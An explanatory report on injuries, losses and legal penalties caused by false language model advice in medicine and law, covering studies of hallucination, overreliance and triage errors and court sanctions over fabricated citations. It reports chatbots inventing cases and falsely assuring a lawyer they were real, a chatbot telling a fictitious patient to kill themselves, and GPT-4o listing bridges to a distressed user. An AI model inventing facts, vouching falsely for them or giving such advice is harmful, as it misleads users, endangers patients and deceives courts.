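# Material harm from false language model advice in medicine, law and finance

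## How does a wrong answer from a chatbot become a material harm?

A language model is a computer system trained to predict text, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT use one to answer questions. People ask chatbots about symptoms, leases, lawsuits and savings. Some of the answers are false, and others leave out something vital. A material harm occurs when a person acts on such an answer and suffers an injury, a financial loss or a legal penalty as a result. Merely believing a false answer does not count. The developer builds the model, and the deployer offers it to the public in a product or service. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT.

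*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a taxonomy from the AI company DeepMind published before ChatGPT existed, sorts 21 risks into six areas. One risk, listed under "misinformation harms", is material harm from false or poor information, "e.g. in medicine or law". In its invented example, a user reports a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision, and asks whether their health is at risk. The model replies that they are probably hungover. A footnote explains that these are symptoms of an aneurysm and need emergency care. Doctors would call the reply undertriage, which means advice less urgent than the case requires.

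The entry counts omissions as well as falsehoods, since an answer without a critical fact can leave a person with the same dangerous belief. It mentions financial loss only as a possible result of false legal advice, for instance about which drugs or weapons a person may own. The DeepMind researchers labeled the risk "observed", their term for something already seen and in need of a remedy, although their example was a test. Medical practitioners had asked a chatbot built on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it answered "I think you should". The researchers left open what accuracy, if any, is enough for a deployer to release such a system.

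### From answer to loss

A wrong answer from a chatbot causes material harm only if the user believes it, acts on it without checking, and is harmed as a result, so accuracy alone doesn't determine whether harm occurs. A user's skepticism, a pharmacist's question or luck can prevent it. In law, the harm may be a sanction, a penalty that a court imposes for misconduct, as when a lawyer files a brief citing cases that a chatbot made up.

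*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*) describes a 60-year-old man who had read about the ill effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and ate it in place of salt for three months. It is hard to reconstruct what ChatGPT told him. He came to an emergency department worried that his neighbor was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood held 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter, where the normal range ends at 7.3. He recovered over a three-week stay.

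The physicians established that the man had been poisoned, and they learned from him that he had consulted ChatGPT. They had no access to the chat log and wrote that they would never know for certain what he had read. From the dates, they inferred that he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. They thought the swap he had read about was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. If so, the answer may have been chemically correct but harmful because of what it left out. The man also had a plan of his own, and it is unknown what he would have eaten without the chatbot.

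An OpenAI spokesperson responded by pointing to terms of use that tell customers not to rely on the output as their only source, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*.

### Why models state falsehoods

Fluent output that is false or made up is called hallucination. Weidinger and colleagues explained it in 2021 by noting that a language model computes how likely a piece of text is, given the text before it. Likely text is often true, but not always. Training text from the web contains fiction, jokes and errors. Even a model trained only on true sentences would make mistakes. After training on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", it may rate "Leila owns a cat" as quite probable. Some true sentences also become false over time, such as those naming the current president.

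*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on how often a language model produces false statements after its first stage of training. The rate is at least about twice the model's error rate at the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid, less some small correction terms. A model cannot sort statements reliably when the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

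Later training could teach a model to decline to answer or to say that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists GPQA, SWE-bench and HLE among the widely cited tests that grade this way. Developers tune their models to score well on such tests, and the models keep guessing. When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

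The proposed remedy is to change the scoring and state the new rule in the question. The test sets a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p exceeds t. A model with an 80% chance of being right therefore gains on average by answering only when t is below 0.8.

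| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if it answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual scoring) | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | Abstain |

The same formula partly answers the question the DeepMind taxonomy left open, of how much accuracy is enough. The answer depends on how much harm an error does relative to the good a right answer does. If a wrong dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure.

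There are two difficulties. First, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, points out that an incentive does not give a model knowledge of its own chance of being right. A model that is wrongly 95% sure will still answer. Training can help somewhat. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Second, the rule does not penalize omissions, so a reply that correctly names bromide as a chemical substitute for chloride would earn its full point even without a health warning.

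### Is a more accurate model more dangerous?

Weidinger and colleagues suggested that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right 50% of the time, because people will come to rely heavily on the more accurate model and will be unprepared for its mistakes.

A good model could cause more harm than a poor one if users trust it much more. In a purely illustrative example, each model answers 1,000 questions. The poor model makes 500 errors, and its wary users act on 1% of them, resulting in 5 harmful acts. The good model makes 10 errors, and its trusting users act on 90% of them, resulting in 9. Since the poor model makes 50 times as many errors, the good model causes more harm only if its users are more than 50 times as likely to act on an error. This cannot happen if users act on 2% or more of the poor model's errors, because that results in at least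 10 harmful acts, and the good model makes only 10 errors.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's record affects how often people adopt its answers. Students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a set answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued against whatever the student had answered. When students saw the correct solution after each conversation, they adopted the chatbot's false answers in the fifth 96% of the time if it had always been right before, and 71% of the time if it had been right half the time. When they saw no solutions, the record made little difference, and they adopted 90% and 88% of the chatbot's fifth answers,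 true and false together.

The ratio between 96 and 71 is about 1.4, far below 50. With those rates in the example above, the poor model would produce 355 harmful acts and the good one about 10. The groups were small, and the students felt unsure about the final question, which makes people easier to sway. A later experiment in the series used answers that students held with confidence. A chatbot with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time, still only about three times the 21% for one that had always been wrong.

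The claim could still hold if people use a good model far more than a poor one. Jones's students could not stop using a bad advisor, but a person who catches a chatbot in error half the time may stop asking it anything that matters. At the measured rates of belief, the good model would have to attract about 37 times as many questions as the poor one to do more harm in total. That is possible, since few people would ask about chest pain if they expected a wrong answer half the time, but the experiment did not test how much people use a model.

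The students also relied heavily on the chatbot from the first conversation, rather than building up trust as expected under the taxonomy. Their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of errors. Such evidence rarely comes promptly in medicine or finance, where the outcome may arrive months later and have several causes.

### Why people believe and do not check

Overreliance, also called automation bias, means acting on a system's answer with less checking than its error rate warrants. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines it more broadly, as accepting an incorrect AI prediction. That definition would include a sensible user of a very good system who accepts one of its rare errors. The same paper warns that underreliance, the rejection of good advice, can do as much harm.

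Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Between 63% and 70% trusted chatbot information at least somewhat on each of five topics, including health and legal matters. These figures may overstate trust in the country as a whole, because the survey recruited people online and 93% of them had used a chatbot. Respondents still trusted experts more on most topics.

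*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether lay people can tell good medical answers from bad. Four physicians graded GPT-3's answers to 150 patient questions from a telemedicine site. Participants then read a mix of doctors' answers and model answers of high and low accuracy, without being told the source. They called 81% of the doctors' answers valid, 95% of the accurate model answers and 87% of the inaccurate ones. On a scale of 1 to 5, their average likelihood of following the advice was 3.68 for doctors' answers, 4.00 for accurate model answers and 3.85 for inaccurate ones, but the differences were not statistically significant.

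The finding is weaker than the paper's title suggests. An answer counted as low in accuracy even if three physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth "yes", so some of these answers may not have been wrong. GPT-3 is also long out of date. The participants imagined themselves as patients and read single replies, while those in the Oxford trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, held conversations with a chatbot.

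Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, found a similar pattern in law. Their three experiments, with 288 people, used 18 questions on British traffic, planning and property law, each answered once by a lawyer and once by ChatGPT. When the source was hidden, 50 participants rated their willingness to act at 7.23 out of 9 for the model's advice and 6.74 for the lawyers'. The result was repeated in a second group of 78. When participants were told the source, the difference disappeared because their willingness to act on the lawyers' advice rose to the model's level. The study did not grade the advice for accuracy, so it measures appeal and cannot by itself show overreliance, but one pair of answers suggests the danger. A council had refused a homeowner permission for a metal fence. The model advised the homeowner to comply, while the lawyer said that a fence within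 the legal height limits normally needs no permission, whatever its material or color.

Most studies of how people follow AI advice are hard to interpret because following it is often reasonable. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) avoids this problem by using questions about small visual details in films, which the chosen model almost always got wrong. The study comprised five experiments with 3,132 people, who could always decline to answer. In one experiment, a right answer earned ten cents and a wrong one lost ten cents. These stakes match Kalai's rule at t = 0.5, so participants could expect to gain by answering only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. Without AI, participants declined 21% of the time and were right on 33% of questions. With AI, they declined 2% of the time and were right on 17%, while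 their reported confidence rose from 38 to 74. Using a system that rarely abstains seems to make people abstain less too. However, answering film trivia for ten cents is very different from acting on a diagnosis, and participants declined somewhat more often when the stakes were repeated before every question.

Having the means to check an answer may not be enough to prevent harm. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, showed participants a hospital's discharge instructions beside an AI version, which for half of them contained three altered medical details. On average, participants trusted the unaltered AI version more than the altered one. The difference was smaller among those who described themselves as dependent on AI, and printing key passages in bold did not help them. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit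 users who had taken legal advice from AI and found that most reported acting on it without any verification, although some may have checked without mentioning it in their posts.

Knowledge of the subject offers some protection. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), the odds that community health workers trusted a chatbot's advice in clear-cut cases were nearly four times as high for correct advice as for incorrect advice. When the chatbot was presented as coming from the health department, they trusted 90.5% of its correct advice and followed 9.1% of its incorrect advice.

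Medical training does not fully protect physicians from wrong advice, and the form of the answer strongly affects how often they follow it. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians followed a wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time when the model gave its standard output, and 63% to 80% of the time when it gave a ranked list of candidates with the wrong one on top. Citations, a selling point of retrieval (having a model look up documents and base its answer on them), also make physicians more likely to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. When the advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong on their own adopted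 correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but those who had been right on their own resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%.

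## Does medical advice from chatbots help or harm the people who use it?

A chatbot that can answer a medical question correctly may still fail to help the person who asks it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the report of the Oxford trial, measured both how accurately three models answered medical questions on their own and what people learned from talking to them.

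The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine themselves in written scenarios, ten in all, that ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Physicians had decided the right answers beforehand. Three randomly assigned groups each talked to one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which uses retrieval). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

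When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, which used its usual sources, chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, or a little under half of cases. People in all four groups tended to underestimate the urgency. The chatbots therefore neither improved nor worsened people's decisions about care compared with their usual sources, but chatbot users had a poorer idea of what might be wrong. *Publisher Correction* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) later fixed the axis labels of one figure and changed none of these results.

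### Where the knowledge was lost

In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average (66% to 73%, depending on the model), which is 26 percentage points below what the models achieved alone. The share of participants who gave a relevant condition in their final answer was at least 34 points lower still, so the larger drop came after the chatbot had already mentioned something relevant.

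The first loss had much to do with what users typed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out necessary information, and only 7 of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later. The chatbots also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

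The second loss came when users chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Users did barely better, with 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers being relevant.

The usual tests of medical chatbots did not predict these results. The researchers scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The participants went wrong in deciding what to tell the model and which of its suggestions to believe. Exam questions supply the relevant facts and test neither decision.

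The researchers then had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores were unrelated to which scenarios real people found difficult. Their choices were also far too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now out of date. The researchers were unsure whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between the medical knowledge in a model and what its users learn from it. The participants were also healthy people describing an illness they had read about, and pain or fear might make real patients describe their symptoms differently.

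### Does ChatGPT Health miss emergencies?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it at Mount Sinai in New York with 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, for a total of 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to answer each with a letter from A to D, where A meant monitoring at home, C meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D meant going to the emergency department now.

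ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses (52%) about the emergencies. All 64 responses came from four cases, which covered two conditions, each with and without test results. A severe asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other condition was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health noted an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It made no undertriage errors in 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reaction. In mild cases where the patient could have stayed at home, it advised a doctor's visit in 65% of responses.

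Reassurance from family or friends also affected recommendations, but only in borderline cases, where two neighboring levels of care are both reasonable. It raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%. Nearly all the changed recommendations were still clinically acceptable.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that the exam-like prompt had produced much of the 52%. It forced the choice of a letter and ruled out clarifying questions. They put one version of each of the 60 cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied both the wording of the patient's message and the form of the answer. On the four emergency cases, the rate of undertriage moved a great deal:

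| Patient's message | Form of answer | Emergencies undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, with the original prompt | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | Single letter | 21% |

The 50% undertriage rate is weaker confirmation of the Mount Sinai result than it looks, because every undertriaged answer recommended that the patient be seen the same day. The scale had no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", and the two AI judges that converted the answers into letters on the scale chose the latter. Many answers were also conditional, for instance telling the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high. A physician reviewed two of the answers and found both to be appropriate and safe.

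Requiring a model to answer by choosing a letter does not always improve its score. In an earlier experiment by the same group, which described an asthma attack differently, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter.

Only one narrow finding from the Mount Sinai study holds up. When the patient's message described the asthma attack without any measurements, most answers from both ChatGPT Health and the newer models recommended care below the emergency level, in every format. Physicians disagree on whether this is an error, since the reviewing physician did not agree with the original study that the case had to be an emergency. Four cases are too few to estimate how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

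The replication does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe either. The product was unavailable where the researchers worked, so they tested other models. The fair comparison for their 17% is the original study's result on the same versions of the four cases, where ChatGPT Health undertriaged one of the four. They also scored only one reply to one message. Advice such as "Go if your ketones are high" protects only patients who read that far, own a ketone meter and use it, and neither study tested whether patients do.

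### Unsafe answers to everyday questions

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots in late 2024 on 222 common questions about primary care, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" Fifteen physicians graded the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They called an answer problematic if it fell below what a board-certified physician would write, and unsafe if acting on it could harm the patient.

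Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave problematic answers 21.6% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash 27.5%, GPT-4o 31.5% and Llama 43.2%. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to about 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. Some answers were plainly false. For example, Gemini advised that a mother with herpes could bottle-feed her baby milk from the affected breast. That milk can pass on an infection that is often fatal in infants. Other answers were dangerous only in some cases. GPT-4o suggested giving a constipated baby water without asking the baby's age, but water can kill a young infant. The most common fault was not asking about the patient. All four chatbots gave problematic answers to a question about bleeding in pregnancy, where the right advice depends on how far along the pregnancy is.

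Only one physician graded each answer, so some verdicts may reflect personal judgment. The study also did not compare the chatbots with physicians answering the same bare questions, and the chatbots it tested are old.

OpenAI reports that newer models make fewer errors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*, the rate of incorrect health statements fell by 71% in two months with GPT-5.5 Instant, which became available to free users in May 2026. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes a comparison in which physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access, and other physicians reviewed these alongside the models' answers. GPT-5.5 Instant scored higher than the physicians in all five categories. These are real gains in answer quality, but users cannot work out from a 71% fall how many errors remain.

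Outside researchers continued to find failures in the second half of 2026. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that even strong models recommended unnecessary care, missed needed care and changed their advice when the patient's wording changed in clinically meaningless ways. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to score the risk of ChatGPT's replies in real conversations from four countries in the Global South. One of the researchers then read a sample from each country and found a concrete failure in all 128 conversations labeled high-risk. This check can catch false alarms, but not risky replies that Gemini failed to flag.

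Chatbots may no longer make the bromide mistake. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* describes an informal test in October 2026 in which Illingworth put the man's question and five common health questions to four chatbots. None repeated the error, but Illingworth criticized the answers for what they left out.

### Interviewing the user first

Doctors normally ask questions before giving advice, but chatbots mostly answer at once and leave users to decide what to mention, which the Oxford participants did badly. An obvious remedy is for the model to ask questions first.

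*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on the model Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one version the user led the conversation, as in an ordinary chat. The other four asked follow-up questions. Two of these used the standard questions of a medical history, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse, and two generated their own. Every version produced a list of possible diagnoses, which counted as accurate if the participant's actual diagnosis was among the first five.

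All four interviewing versions were significantly more accurate than the user-led chat. Those with standard questions reached 78% and those that chose their own reached 72%, a difference that could be due to chance. The lists were also more accurate than those of physicians who read the same conversations, although the physicians could not ask their own questions.

The "actual diagnosis" was whatever participants reported having heard from a health professional. Only 1,228 of them reported one, and some may have misremembered it or received a wrong one. The study also did not score how users chose from the list of possible diagnoses and decided what to do, which is where the Oxford participants lost the most. A list of five counted as a success even if the right diagnosis was fourth. There is therefore good evidence that interviewing users remedies missing information, but it is still unclear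 whether it leads them to better decisions.

Instructing a model to ask questions before giving advice can work, but it does not guarantee that the model asks the right ones. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested three current models on four scripted cases in July 2026. In one case, the patient opened with a misspelled message about vomiting and possible food poisoning, and revealed only later that they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin. Without instructions, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions in 9 of 12 conversations. With a short instruction to ask first, they never did. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply, although this was the crucial information in the case.

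*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a larger test of 11 models, had a similar result. A brief prompt improved ten of them, but when the right step was to ask for more information, the prompted models did so only 33.5% of the time, often recommending care too early instead.

People do not seem to mind when a chatbot asks them questions. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, had 130 people discuss their own health concerns with an ordinary chatbot and with one that sought context first, and they rated the second more helpful. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 802 adults, 74% felt ready for a doctor's appointment after a structured conversation, compared with 57% after an ordinary one. Physicians also rated the structured conversations as more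 thorough. However, patients' ratings of a conversation did not correspond to physicians' ratings of it, so a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that the advice was good.

### Mental health, search summaries and race

ChatGPT Health has a banner that offers help and links to a suicide and crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it appeared unpredictably. The banner appeared in all 16 responses for a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results. It appeared in four of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, and more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did. The replication did not test the banner.

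Chatbots do much better when they receive all the facts and a clear task. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that the chatbots rated 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were. Of all the chatbots' errors, 97% overstated the urgency. But the messages were typically more than 500 words long and contained everything relevant. People in distress may write far less, or ask about something else. Draelos and colleagues describe an earlier test in which a user mentioned losing their job and asked about tall bridges in New York, and GPT-4o expressed sympathy and listed bridges.

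In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, withdrew the chatbot Tessa after users reported that it had recommended counting calories and losing weight. Such advice would be unremarkable in other settings, but it can worsen an eating disorder. Tessa had begun as a scripted program, and the company that ran it had since added generative AI.

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, reach people who never chose to consult a chatbot. Google withdrew them for certain health questions after the Guardian reported inaccuracies, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI says free ChatGPT health errors fell 71 percent* (2026). The summaries also complicate any repeat of the Oxford trial, because a control group using a search engine may now read a language model's advice too.

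Early models also repeated debunked ideas about race. Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, asked four models nine questions, five times each. All four gave some answers based on false beliefs, such as the idea that doctors should calculate kidney function differently for Black patients. In 2026 Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race on ChatGPT Health's triage. It undertriaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, but the data are compatible with a rate anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher for Black patients. Their comparison also tested only whether a patient's race changes the advice, so a model could pass while still giving the race-based kidney formula to anyone who asked.

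## How often do language models get the law wrong, and what have courts done about it?

In law, evidence of harm comes from court rulings as well as experiments. Opposing lawyers and judges look up the cases a brief cites. If some of those cases do not exist, the judge may explain in a public ruling how they got into the brief and who must pay.

### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known ruling is *Mata v. Avianca*, which Judge Castel issued in federal court in New York in June 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart hit his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had suspended the deadline. He had always practiced in state courts, and his firm's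 research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. The reply supported the argument but cited no cases. He then asked for case law, for specific holdings and for "more cases", and ChatGPT made them up. It gave him only summaries and excerpts, which he quoted in a brief filed on March 1, 2023. Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca had checked its style but had read none of the cases.

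On March 15 Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, but Schwartz and LoDuca did not withdraw the brief. The court also searched for the cases without success, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He filed excerpts generated by ChatGPT, with a sworn statement that Schwartz had written for him. Castel called the legal analysis in one supposed appeals court decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, "gibberish". The decision began as a claim over a man's death, became a complaint by a different man who had been denied a seat on an overbooked flight, and broke off without a conclusion.

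Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case and whether the others were fake. It answered that they were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main US legal databases. He gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. In May he suggested that ChatGPT's assurances had misled him before he filed. In June he wrote that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was fake. By the time of the April filing, he had also looked for the full text of Varghese and failed to find it.

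The lawyers first admitted where the cases came from on May 25. Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 in total and ordered them to write to Mata and to the judges falsely named as having written the opinions. The penalty was mainly for standing by the cases after others had questioned them. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had told the truth soon after Avianca's reply or his own April orders. Because he was acting on his own initiative, he had to find bad faith, and careless research by Schwartz would not have been enough. He based the finding against Schwartz on the April filing and Schwartz's misleading statements afterward. He found that LoDuca's bad faith began earlier, when LoDuca signed the March brief without making any inquiry.

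### What the count of cases measures

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of rulings from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes a few rulings in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database held 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 1,455 on May 17, 2026. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 cases listed by October 10, 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

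People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587. The number for lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026 when Vaquill AI counted the entries in October.

Courts tend to be more lenient with people who represent themselves than with lawyers. Charlotin listed 30 cases worldwide involving self-represented people for January 14 to 26, 2026. Courts issued warnings in half of them and ordered the person to pay money in only two. But in one of the 30, a judge recommended dismissing the lawsuit permanently, and in June 2023 a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented man's complaint and ordered him to pay the other side's fees and costs.

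These figures count only detected cases, so they cannot show how often language models get the law wrong. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of filings that people prepared with AI, which nobody knows. An invented case enters the database only if somebody notices it, the court discusses it, and Charlotin learns of the ruling. As UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out, we know only about the cases in which someone got caught. The count could rise because more people use AI or because judges check more carefully, even if the models make fewer errors.

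The database also cannot show which models are worst. Of its 587 entries for US lawyers, 466 list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT is named most often, but it is also very widely used.

The errors are also changing. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, Elrod (2026) observed that they now often involve false quotations or legal claims attributed to real cases. These are harder to spot than fake cases, so courts may be missing a growing share of them.

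### Who pays for the errors

The largest penalties are now far higher than the one in Mata. *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* was a family dispute over an Oregon winery. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), the plaintiffs' briefs contained 15 fake cases and eight invented quotations. Their side deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supported, and the judge called this a coverup. He dismissed the plaintiffs' lawsuit in December 2025 and fined the lead lawyer $15,500. Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) describes a second order, in March 2026, for $94,704 in costs and fees. A local lawyer who had failed to take a meaningful part in the case had to pay 15% of that. In total, the two lawyers owed about $110,000.

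In March 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each and ordered them to pay their opponents' legal fees for three appeals, plus double costs. Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, listed more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements in their briefs. When the court asked whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations, the lawyers refused to answer and accused it of harassment. The court never established that AI had written the briefs. Bush explained that smaller fines "have plainly been inadequate", since the same problem kept recurring. The court did not sanction the client, but Bush noted that judges would now view the lawyers' other cases with skepticism, which harms their other clients.

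Most penalties remain much smaller. Vaquill AI found a dollar figure in 158 of the US entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000, less than the fine in Mata. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* also reports sanctions of $3,000 in a Delaware case. Penalties in the worst cases have grown much larger, but the evidence doesn't show that the usual fine has risen.

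Candor still affects the penalty, as it did in Mata. In the Fletcher case, the lawyer blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" for 16 fabricated quotations and did not mention AI until the court asked her directly. The court fined her $2,500, and Elrod wrote that an honest response would probably have brought a lesser sanction. Courts may also suspend lawyers, which can be a harsher punishment than the fine. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months, according to Toohey's *Orange County immigration attorneys suspended for filing briefs filled with AI-hallucinated errors*.

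Clients can suffer even when they have done nothing wrong. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer paid from public funds to handle a man's appeal of his prison sentence used AI to draft two briefs that misstated the law. The Sixth Circuit refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal and replaced him, so his client had to wait longer while new briefs were written. In June 2026 Oregon's highest court dismissed a petition because of false AI-generated citations, as OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) reports.

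Opponents lose time and money investigating cases that do not exist. Avianca did not ask to be reimbursed, so it bore its own expenses. Other opponents have since started asking for reimbursement, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. In one Illinois case, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that had discovered their fake citations.

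### Courts outside the United States

Charlotin lists a case earlier than Mata, in which Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais in April 2023 for a filing that included a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

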